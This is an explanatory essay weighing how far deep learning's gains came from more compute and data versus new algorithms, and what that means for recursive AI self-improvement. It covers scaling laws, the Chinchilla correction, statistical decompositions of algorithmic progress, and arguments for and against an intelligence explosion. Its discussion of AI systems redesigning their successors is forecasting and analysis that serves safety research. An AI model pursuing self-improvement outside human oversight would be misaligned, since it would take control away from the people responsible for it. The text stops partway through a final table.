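# How much of deep learning's progress came from scaled inputs, and what that implies for AI self-improvement

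## The claim that AI has improved like an ordinary tool

Nearly all of today's leading AI systems use deep learning, in which a program with a very large number of adjustable values learns from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote, as older software did. AI companies now use these systems to help build the next ones, which makes an old idea more relevant. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) states explicitly what Good left implicit, that the process can repeat, with one AI system creating a second, which creates a third. Writers on the subject call this recursive self-improvement.

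Some sceptics respond that AI has advanced as ordinary tools do, through more computing power, more and better data, and a great deal of careful engineering. They say researchers found better algorithms by costly trial and error, without any special insight into what intelligence is. They conclude that a technology that improves this way will not take off merely because AI now does some of the engineering.

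That is really a bundle of three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The input claim: gains in capability came mostly from computing power, data and engineering.
2. The search claim: researchers found the new algorithms themselves by trial and error that used a lot of computing power.
3. The tool claim: AI systems that do AI research will therefore speed up progress only as earlier tools did.

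People who make this claim can accept that AI's gains are real, because the dispute is over where those gains came from. Nathan Lambert, who has trained language models, doubts that a take-off is coming. Yet in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he describes coding assistants as superhuman and considers language models good enough for plenty of very valuable knowledge work.

### How training works

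A neural network is a long series of simple calculations. The input, such as the words of a sentence, enters as a list of numbers. The network multiplies these by its own adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple function, and repeats the process over many layers. The final numbers represent a prediction. A new network has random weights, so it predicts nonsense. Training is the search for weights that produce better predictions.

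A language model's basic task is to predict the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be only a piece of a word). The model assigns a probability to every candidate. Its error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, which is about 0.69 for a probability of one in two and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The training program calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change the error, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this on more text. The model's loss is its average error on text outside the training set, so a lower loss means better predictions.

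Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. It grows with the size of the network and the amount of data. The architecture is the network's structure, which determines which values get multiplied together. The optimizer is the rule that uses the calculated gradients to change the weights. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training starts, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each change. A learning rate that is too low wastes compute, and one that is too high can make training fail, so a better method can easily perform worse than an inferior one if its settings are poorly chosen.

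Developers train language models in two stages. In pretraining, the first and larger stage, the model learns to predict text. Post-training is everything they do to the model afterwards, including reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different actions and the training program strengthens the ones that earned a reward.

Compute and data are clearly inputs, and a new architecture or optimizer is an algorithm, but engineering is harder to classify. Rewriting a program so that the same arithmetic keeps more chips busy looks like engineering. Changing the arithmetic slightly to suit the chips could count as either engineering or a new algorithm. If engineering counts as an input and includes every useful change to the software, the claim that progress came from scaled inputs becomes true by definition. Testing that claim requires counting new algorithms separately.

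### Redesigned cognition, and how to test the three claims

A rival to the sceptics' view is that AI could improve itself recursively. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who described this in 2008 as "an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms". Such a system would work out why its procedures for drawing inferences and making plans succeed and where they waste effort, then write better ones. It would use those better procedures in the next round of redesign. Ordinary tools lack this feedback loop. A faster compiler, for example, saves programmers time but doesn't make them any smarter.

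Present-day training does not look much like this. Researchers change the data, the architecture or the optimizer, train again, and check the results. The procedures a model uses to reason emerge from training without anyone writing them down. But this doesn't establish that AI has improved like an ordinary tool. An AI system could still improve itself in a cruder way, by finding better training methods without ever understanding its own reasoning. Each new method could produce a system that is better at finding the next one.

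The cleanest test of the input claim is to give an old method and a new one the same compute and data, and to tune their settings with equal care. The result supports the claim if the old method comes close, and counts against it if the old method would need, say, a hundred times more compute to catch up. But the new method's advantage may grow with compute, which complicates the comparison. Scaling laws (fitted formulas that predict loss from compute, model size or data) help to check whether it does.

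The search claim is about history, so the evidence is the record of how researchers found their methods. Long lists of failed variants would support it, as would methods that were explained only after they worked, or ideas whose value became clear only in large runs. Methods derived from theory would count against it, as would methods found in small experiments and then scaled up without trouble. Many real cases will be hard to classify. For example, someone may think of an idea at a whiteboard but need a large run to show that it is good. Both the thought and the compute are necessary in that case, so the question is which was scarcer.

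Scarcity of compute also connects the history to the forecast. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) attributes to sceptics the view that compute and cognitive labour are "gross complements". Broadly, this means that having much more of one is worth little without more of the other, because ideas eventually have to be tested in compute-intensive experiments. If that is right, a million automated researchers with no extra chips would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. The tool claim would gain support if AI agents sped up coding and tuning but the wait for experiments still limited the pace of progress. It would lose support if agents with a fixed stock of chips found methods as valuable as those human researchers find, and if each generation of agents did so faster than the last. A short run of success would not be enough, because, as *What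 Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) points out, even demonstrated gains in a system's ability to improve systems over a limited number of generations do not necessarily imply sustained acceleration.

Whether the tool claim follows from the other two is a separate question. People who agree about AI's past draw opposite conclusions about its future.

### Sutton's "bitter lesson"

The best-known argument for the power of computation in AI is Rich Sutton's two-page essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use computation win in the end, by a large margin. Available computing power hardly changes during a single project, so the quickest way to get better results is to build in what people already know about the subject. But over a somewhat longer period, the cost of computation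 falls exponentially. If it halves every two years, the same money buys about thirty times as much computation after a decade, and a method that can use all of it overtakes one that relies on expert knowledge.

Sutton gives four examples. In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Search also succeeded in Go twenty years later, along with self-play, in which a program plays against itself to learn how promising a position is. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, entries that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical models that did far more computation. Deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge and used even more computation. In computer vision, researchers once wrote programs that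 looked for edges or "generalized cylinders". Modern networks keep only convolution (running the same small filter across the whole image) and a few built-in invariances, and they perform much better.

Sutton's essay is easily mistaken for a statement of the input claim. In every example, the winner was a method that somebody had to invent: deep search, hidden Markov models, self-play, convolution. In Sutton's account of speech recognition, massive computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good ...". Sutton opposes building in knowledge of chess or phonemes, and recommends a general procedure, search or learning, that can acquire such knowledge. Someone who credits half of all progress to new algorithms could accept nearly every line of the essay, provided the algorithms were general.

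The essay also doesn't measure anything. Sutton picked four prominent cases and did not try to estimate, for example, how much of the success in Go came from self-play and how much from faster machines. He says almost nothing about how researchers found the winning methods. The closing passage is also hard to reconcile with the claim that AI has improved like an ordinary tool. Sutton wants agents that "can discover like we can", and argues that good approximations to a complicated world should be found by "our methods, not by us". An AI system that uses computing power to search for better learning algorithms would be a natural next step in that programme.

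### The sceptics and their opponents

The economist Robin Hanson comes closest to arguing directly from the way AI has been progressing. Hanson argues against a scenario, reproduced in Muehlhauser (2016), *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, in which a single AI system with a small team and tiny resources finds one big innovation in software architecture and races ahead of the world. In *Foom Update* ("foom" is slang for such a take-off), Hanson contrasts this scenario with recent systems, which had relatively simple architectures, basic algorithms, enormous numbers of parameters and very large datasets, and had done "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement". Hanson called this weak evidence because truly advanced AI was still a long way off, and noted that architecture seemed to influence performance substantially, which fits less well with the claim that progress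 came from scaled inputs.

Hanson was writing when these systems were more demonstrations than products, and his remark about self-improvement is now dated. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems as increasingly integral to the research pipeline at leading AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that people at the company wrote the code on their laptops in 2021–2023, and that by 2025–2026 coding agents could write and edit it themselves, sometimes whole files at a time. These systems are helping to build AI, but they are still some way from redesigning their own minds.

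François Chollet, who created the Keras deep learning library, argues that a brain is one piece of a larger system of body, environment, other people and culture, and that the environment is currently the bottleneck. He makes this argument in the essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", whose summary Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. In an interview clip, AI Podcast's *François Chollet: Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he grants that recursive self-improvement is real but says that it typically doesn't explode, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

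The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also reason from bottlenecks. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they present AI as a tool that people can and should stay in control of. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they reject the idea that self-improvement leads to superintelligence, arguing that better technical design cannot remove the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems. Their position could therefore hold even if the input claim is false. It is more vulnerable if the tool claim is false, and they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement arrives.

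Kapoor and Narayanan make the bottleneck argument more exact in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) by using Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering for how much speeding up one part of a process speeds up the whole. If AI does half of the research work a hundred times faster and the other half takes as long as before, the whole runs only about twice as fast. They do expect quick progress where a computer can easily verify success, as with making existing systems more efficient.

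Lambert, the sceptic closest to the tool claim above, accepts that models are becoming central to their own development but still expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. Lambert argues that agents are good at reducing a single number, such as the loss, while the best human researchers make many ideas work together. Ten thousand copies of similar models, on this view, tend to propose similar things. Lambert also reports that AutoML, software that searched automatically for architectures and settings, caused excitement around 2017–2022 but never changed researchers' jobs. This is one practitioner's judgement, and Lambert allows that language models will do more than AutoML did.

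*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), written before the current systems existed, makes the opposing case. It takes the central issue to be the return on reinvested intelligence, and illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor. Physicists describe a reactor by a number k, roughly how many new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if k is below 1. The 1942 reactor ran at a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. If some of the neutrons had not been briefly delayed, the same k would have doubled it every tenth of a second.

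For AI, a k below 1 means that self-improvement fizzles out. Suppose an AI that puts in w units of work gets back only log(w). If w is a million, the return is about 13.8, and reinvesting that raises the next return by only about 0.00001. A k slightly above 1 gives steady exponential growth, like that of the world economy. A k far above 1, with quick reinvestment, gives an explosion, and Yudkowsky has two main reasons to expect one. First, the fossil record shows no sign that each further improvement in the brains of human ancestors took evolution ten times as long as the one before. Second, people with essentially unchanged brains produced all the technology in history, so past growth curves cannot show what happens once the inventor can improve too. The second reason directly challenges the claim that AI has improved like an ordinary tool, because every earlier tool belongs to that history.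 It shows that the old trend may break, but not that growth will speed up.

Yudkowsky also denies something close to the input claim. The paper asserts that in any visibly improving field of computing, modern algorithms on a ten-year-old computer usually beat ten-year-old algorithms on a modern one. Its example is chess, which was also Sutton's first case. By Yudkowsky's figures, Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov largely by brute force, had a rating of around 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations per second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the speed, 2.4 billion operations per second. The comparison is rough because the ratings rest on different opponents, but a 500-point gap means that the stronger side should score about 95%. For neural networks, researchers can test the claim directly by training old designs on modern hardware.

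## What scaling laws predict about scale and new methods

When researchers train the same kind of model at many sizes, its loss falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows. They usually describe the curve with this formula:

L = E + A·C^(−α)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, the error that even a perfect predictor would make because a writer's next word isn't always predictable. The rest, L − E, is the reducible loss. Researchers fit A and α to their training runs. A sets the height of the curve, and the exponent α sets how fast it falls.

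Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−α), which is a fall of about 21% if α is 0.10. Suppose the irreducible loss E is 1.9 and a model has a loss of 2.9, so its reducible loss is 1.0. Ten times the compute brings the total loss down to 2.69, and a hundred times brings it to 2.53. Halving the reducible loss takes about a thousand times the compute if α is 0.10, and about a million times if α is 0.05.

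This supports the claim that much of deep learning's progress came from scaled inputs, because a developer with more money and no new ideas can still move down the curve. But doing so is expensive, and a new method might lower the curve or make it steeper.

### Three sets of scaling laws

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu, 2017) measured how error falls with more training data. The team trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on increasingly large subsets of each dataset, and error followed a power law in every case. The exponents mostly lay between 0.07 and 0.35, below the 0.5 or 1 suggested by earlier theory. Better methods lowered the error curves without making them steeper. Two different architectures for word prediction both had an exponent of about 0.066, and a better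 optimizer cut the error of a character-level model by about 5% with almost no change in slope. The team recommended scaling as the lower-risk route to progress, since advances in architecture often depend on "unreliable epiphany".

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did this for the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. They found that size mattered far more than shape. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Their power laws had no E term, so their compute exponent of about 0.05 describes the fall in total loss and can't be compared with the α above, which describes the fall in reducible loss. In the example above, total loss fell by 7% while reducible loss fell by 21%.

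Kaplan and colleagues also asked how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and data. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND operations, so a larger model must train on fewer tokens. They concluded that as compute C increases, N should grow as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much text. Developers followed this result, building very large models and training most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

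At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a formula with separate terms for size and data:

L = E + P/N^p + Q/D^q

The second term is the loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the loss from stopping after D tokens. Minimising the sum for a fixed budget C makes N and D both grow roughly as C^0.5. It also gives the simpler formula again, with α equal to pq/(p + q). With the fitted values of p = 0.34 and q = 0.28, α is about 0.15.

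Hoffmann and colleagues tested the new rule by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an existing model four times its size. Putting both models into the fitted formula shows where Gopher's compute went wrong:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.69 |
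| Loss from limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted total loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher.

### Why Kaplan's split was wrong

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected one thing at a time. On one dataset, the exponent for model size started at 0.84. (Kaplan's raw figure was 0.88, and the published 0.73 already included a correction for batch size.) Kaplan had left out the compute used by the network's last layer, which is a large share of the total in small models. Counting it lowered the exponent to 0.71. Kaplan had also used a long warmup, the opening phase in which the learning rate gradually rises. Small models had to train on more text than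 they needed to get past it, so the need for data seemed to grow slowly with compute. A shorter warmup lowered the exponent to 0.60. Tuning the optimizer's settings separately for each model size lowered it to 0.50, which is Chinchilla's figure. The way the learning rate declines during training, which Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed for the discrepancy, mattered little.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) found much of the same answer, mostly by algebra. Pearce and Song took Chinchilla's formula, left out the parameters that Kaplan had not counted, and restricted it to models as small as Kaplan's, which gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78.

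The Chinchilla rule was an improvement in method because it gave a better model for the same compute. But it fixed a mistake in accounting and tuning, which did not require a new theory of how networks learn. That fits the sceptics' picture of careful engineering better than one of deep insight.

### What a new method is worth

The usual measure of a new method is its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines this gain as a function f(C) of the old method's compute C, instead of a single number. If the old method reaches some loss with compute C, the new one reaches the same loss with C/f(C).

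Suppose the old method has coefficient A and exponent α, and the new one has coefficient B and exponent β. Both have the same E, which depends on the text and not on the model. Equal loss then means

A·C^(−α) = B·(C/f)^(−β)

and solving for f gives

f(C) = (A/B)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the improvement is scale-invariant, meaning the gain is the same at every scale. It can still be valuable, because loss falls so slowly as compute grows. With both exponents at 0.10, a method that cuts the reducible loss by 10% matches what the old method would achieve with 2.9 times the compute.

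If β is larger than α, the gain grows with compute, and the improvement is scale-dependent. Take α = 0.08 and β = 0.10. The power of C is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and 100,000^0.2 is 10. A method worth 5 times the compute at 10^18 FLOP is therefore worth 50 times at 10^23, although nobody has had a new idea in between. (If β is smaller than α, the gain shrinks, and the old method eventually wins.)

Exponents are one source of scale dependence, and the rule for splitting compute between model size and training data is another. Assuming developers followed each rule, Gundlach and colleagues derive the gain from replacing Kaplan's split with Chinchilla's. By their formula, the gain is a factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and 7 at 10^23. Kaplan's split was almost as good as Chinchilla's at the scale where Kaplan tested it.

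### Why the rate of progress depends on the starting point

Researchers often express algorithmic progress as the yearly rate at which the compute needed for a given level of performance falls. That rate is ambiguous when gains depend on scale. Suppose the whole field adopts the new method from the example above and then stops inventing, while compute keeps growing 4.1-fold a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models. The measured rate of progress would be 33% a year with the old method as the baseline (4.1^0.2 is 1.33), but zero with the new method as the baseline.

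Gundlach and colleagues find the same when they extrapolate from their own experiments to a series of ever larger Transformers with mixture-of-experts layers, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. The series appears to improve by about 63% a year when compared with the LSTM, the recurrent network that was standard before the Transformer, but its gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two, which means a yearly improvement of zero. A newsletter post from the research group Epoch AI concludes that many of the efficiency gains credited to a continuing series of new algorithms could have come from scaling up a few algorithms.

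This weakens a common argument against the input claim, that a high rate of algorithmic progress is evidence of many new ideas. It does not show that ideas were unimportant, because the growing gain in the example needs both the new method and the extra compute, and there is no neutral way to divide the credit between them. The formula does show that the measured gain would have stopped growing if compute had stopped growing.

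### Do the data set the exponent?

Whether new methods can steepen the curve depends on what determines the exponent. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) proposes a geometric explanation, which *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) develops further. Natural data vary in only a limited number of independent ways, d. A model in effect divides this d-dimensional space into small regions and makes a separate prediction in each. Halving the width of the regions takes 2^d times as many parameters or examples, so the exponent is proportional to 1/d. Sharma and Kaplan put it at about 4/d, a formula with no term for the architecture. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 for model size would then mean that text has about 53 dimensions.

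Bahri and colleagues found that changing the input images or adding noise to them strongly affected the exponent. The predicted link with d held well for artificial data generated by another network but was less clear for real images.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that predicting text requires many separate facts and abilities, and that the k-th most common is useful with a frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)). A network learns the most common ones first. After it has learned n of them, the reducible loss is the total frequency of the rest, which is proportional to n^(−α). If each takes up the same number of parameters, loss falls as a power of model size with the same exponent, which here too is determined by the data.

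If these theories are right, new architectures give only scale-invariant gains. That would support the input claim but weaken the search claim. Hestness and colleagues pointed out that if all methods improve at the same rate with scale, researchers can compare architectures on small datasets and scale up the best one. Finding a better method would then take little compute. Scale-dependent methods are harder to find with little compute, because their advantage may not appear in a small test.

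There is evidence that architecture matters. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech by Droppo and Elibol in which Transformers had a steeper scaling curve than LSTMs, and they found the same for text in their own experiments. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies of mixture-of-experts models, one estimating a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20. The estimates differ widely, but the gain grows with compute in both studies.

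These results may be compatible with those of Hestness and colleagues, whose two word-prediction architectures were both recurrent, meaning that they read text in order and carry forward a summary of it. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs predicted words near the start of a passage as well as Transformers did, but fell behind further in, where there was more preceding text to use. In terms of Michaud's model, an LSTM may need more parameters than a Transformer to learn skills that depend on distant text. If the rarer skills are also the ones that need more parameters, the LSTM's curve will be flatter on the same data. The data may set the best possible slope, while a poor architecture falls short of it. The theory is too unsettled to decide this. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, counted at least three rival explanations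 of the exponents and called their causes poorly understood.

### What a smooth curve can hide

All of these formulas predict loss rather than capability. By the fitted formula, Gopher and Chinchilla differ by only about 0.06 in loss, yet their MMLU scores differ by 7.6 points. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 puzzles, some much rarer than others. The average loss fell smoothly as the networks grew, but each puzzle went abruptly from unsolved to solved. An ability that is rare in ordinary text could matter a great deal to users and barely affect the loss. Pretraining loss also leaves out whatever post-training adds, and Forethought notes that nobody has a comparable formula for the gains from reinforcement learning.

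A smooth curve also doesn't show that scaling was easy, because the published curve shows the runs that worked, after people had found out how to make them work. When the larger language models trained by Hestness and colleagues began to drift above the predicted line, the team searched for better hyperparameters, and larger batches and learning rates usually closed much of the gap. Porian and colleagues found that a curve fitted to small runs extrapolated well only when they had tuned the optimizer for each model size. Most of this work was tuning, though, so it is evidence for the importance of engineering more than of new ideas.

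A smooth curve can hide a mistake. Kaplan and colleagues reported an almost perfect power law between compute and loss but recommended the wrong split of compute between model size and data. Porian and colleagues found that two of the errors had nearly cancelled out. Poor training settings made the small models' loss too high, and leaving the last layer out of the compute count made their compute look too low.

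## Statistical studies of what made published models better

Scaling laws describe how one kind of model improves with more compute. Published models differ in compute, data and methods, and newer ones usually have both more compute and better methods. Several research groups have tried to separate these causes statistically. They collect published models with a known training compute, release date and test score, then fit a formula in which the score depends on compute and date. If two models used the same compute and the later one scores higher, the difference counts as algorithmic progress. This includes better data, unless the researchers measure data quality separately.

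### Dividing the credit

Suppose an old model scores 40% on a test and a new one, with more compute and better methods, scores 80%. Nobody trained the two models in between, one with old methods and new compute and one with new methods and old compute, so the researchers use the fitted formula to predict their scores:

| | Old compute | New compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old methods | 40% | 55% |
| New methods | 50% | 80% |

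Adding compute first credits it with 15 points and the methods with the other 25. Adding the methods first credits them with 10 points and compute with 30. A Shapley decomposition averages each factor's credit over all possible orders, of which there are two here and six with three factors. Compute therefore gets 22.5 of the 40 points (56%) and methods get 17.5 (44%).

In this example, 15 of the 40 points appear only when both changes are present. The Shapley rule splits these points evenly, which is a reasonable convention but doesn't show what caused the progress. The division of credit also depends on the two predicted scores, so it is unreliable if the formula that predicts them is inaccurate.

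### Image classifiers and early language models

The first well-known measurement used retraining instead of a fitted formula. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much compute later image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the wave of interest in deep learning. They trained each classifier, mostly from public code, until it reached AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. By 2019 the best classifier needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, a halving every 16 months. Moore's law, the long-running trend of improvement in chips, gave an 11-fold gain over the same period.

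The figure of 44 depends on details of the training runs. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and counting only those 62 would lower the gain to 30-fold. Changing how the learning rate declined in the newer models often multiplied their measured efficiency by two to four. Hernandez and Brown still think 44 is probably too low, because it leaves out the progress that made AlexNet possible. Nobody knows how much compute the methods of 2011 would have needed to match AlexNet.

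They also compared the growth in efficiency with the growth in compute. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold, while efficiency rose 25-fold. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold rise in "effective compute", the compute that the old methods would have needed. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute makes up about 80% of that rise.

Choosing AlexNet's accuracy as the target affects the answer. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated that the compute needed for 60% accuracy on ImageNet (by a stricter measure than Hernandez and Brown's) halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every 0.7 months. Old methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, but may be almost unable to reach a hard one with any amount. Fitting one formula to all the models averages over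 many targets, but *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that this takes a lot of data and assumes a particular form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

Erdil and Besiroglu fitted such a formula to roughly a hundred vision models and found that compute requirements halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. They then used Shapley values to compare pairs of well-known models, attributing 25–70% of the improvement to algorithms, 30–55% to compute, and the rest to larger datasets. The share attributed to algorithms fell from 71% between AlexNet and ResNeXt-101 to 25% between ResNeXt-101 and BiT-L, which used much more compute and data.

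Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the same approach to text. They collected over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and adapted the Chinchilla formula:

L = P/(N·e^(gt))^p + Q/(D·e^(ht))^q

N and D are again the model's parameters and training tokens, and t is the number of years since a reference date. Each year of progress has the same effect as making the model e^g times larger and the dataset e^h times larger. Since training compute is roughly 6ND, efficiency grows by a factor of e^(g+h) a year. (The team left out the irreducible loss because the data were too noisy to estimate it.)

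By this method, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, a nearly threefold efficiency gain each year. The preprint gave a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, Ho and colleagues widened this to a 90% interval of around 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to yearly efficiency gains from 64-fold down to 1.5-fold.

In the preprint, Ho and colleagues attribute 60–95% of the performance gains to larger models and datasets, and 5–40% to better algorithms. The algorithmic share was largest, at about 41%, between a recurrent network from 2012 and an LSTM from 2016, and smallest, at about 5%, between an early Transformer from 2018 and GPT-2 from 2019. They found no slowdown in algorithmic progress after 2018. They think the share probably fell because investment in compute grew faster than algorithms improved.

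They also estimated that the Transformer had a compute-equivalent gain of about 7, with an interval from 3 to 46, equivalent to almost two years of the field's average progress. This estimate may be too low if the Transformer also made it practical to use much more compute, because the formula would count the resulting gains as scaling. According to Epoch AI's summary of the study, the Chinchilla rule was worth another 8 to 16 months of progress.

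Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms, compared with a roughly million-fold increase in physical compute. However, no pair of models in the dataset shows even a 10,000-fold gain, and Ho and colleagues warn that some innovations may help only at large scales.

### A study of 809 models

The strongest recent evidence for the input claim is Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Their regression is

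ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.79·log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

where y is the model's score after a correction for random guessing and C is its training compute. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 for a score of 50% and 2.2 for a score of 90%. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. The period term measures progress that all developers shared, and the developer term measures how much better one company's models are than others with the same compute and date. The remainder covers whatever is particular to a single model.

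Dividing any of these terms by 0.79 gives the equivalent change in compute, in powers of ten. The period term is 0.69 higher for models from the last nine months of the sample than for those from the first year. Since 0.69/0.79 is about 0.88, and 10^0.88 is about 7.5, shared progress had the same effect as using about 7.5 times as much compute.

Mertens and colleagues used this equation to compare the best model in the first period, Llama 2 70B, with the best in the last, GPT-4.5. They also used it to compare an early model that scored at least 15% with the smallest later model from a major developer that also scored at least 15%.

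| | Best models | Smallest models scoring at least 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Models compared | Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 and Minitron 4B |
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Training compute | up about 5,000-fold | down 50-fold |
| Change in log-odds from compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| From shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| From the developer's own technology | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| From the individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
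| Total change (rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

For the best models, the gain attributed to compute is larger than the total improvement. By this equation, Llama 2 would have scored about 89% with 5,000 times the compute and no other change, and about 47% with two years of shared progress and no extra compute. The negative figure for the individual model means GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model of its time.

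The paper's headline figure, that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, is compute's share of a model's score rather than of the change in score between models. This share rose from 77% for Llama 2 to 88% for GPT-4.5, but it depends on which level of compute is treated as zero, because the logarithm of compute has no natural zero. The change between two models doesn't depend on that choice, and it supports the same conclusion more strongly.

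The result is very different below the frontier. The compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold among major developers, and about 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included. Shared progress and the developers' own technology contributed about equally to the 50-fold reduction. Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's used it 2.3 times as efficiently. Within a single company, models at the 10th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times as much compute as models at the 90th.

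Not all of this is due to better algorithms. Mertens and colleagues count high-quality datasets and teacher models as part of a developer's own technology. A small model can learn from the outputs of a larger teacher model, and Epoch AI notes that compute counts typically leave out the compute used to train the teacher. Some of the compute that appears to have been saved may therefore have been used earlier, to train the teacher.

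The estimate of shared progress also varies over time and with the models included. The period term is almost the same for the middle of the sample as for the end (0.70 and 0.69), so nearly all the measured progress came early. The regression coefficients for major developers alone imply a shared gain of only 2.2-fold, which is too uncertain to distinguish from no gain. Restricting the sample further to the larger half of those developers' models raises the implied gain to about 50-fold. In that group, which includes GPT-4.5, ten times the compute adds only 0.47 to the log-odds, so these coefficients attribute much less of GPT-4.5's success to compute.

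### Faster estimates

Another weakness of the earlier work is that any one test soon becomes too easy. To address this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They placed each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and its score should rise along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases. Models can then be compared on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

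The team next related capability to training compute F:

capability = k·ln(F) + b

Here k measures how much capability improves with added compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. An ordinary regression cannot easily separate the two, because compute and methods have improved together. The team therefore estimated k within the Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, where models of different sizes share the same training recipe, and got an average of 0.168. With that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

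The estimate depends heavily on which model family is used. Llama 2 alone gives a 4-fold yearly gain, while Llama 3.1 alone gives 20-fold. The intervals together run from 1-fold to 50-fold. If extra compute did little for the Llama 3.1 models, better methods and data must explain more of the progress across the industry. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

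Epoch AI has collected these and other estimates of yearly gains, including one by Aaron Scher and another by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, both from 2025. The estimates for pretraining, or mostly pretraining, are:

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|
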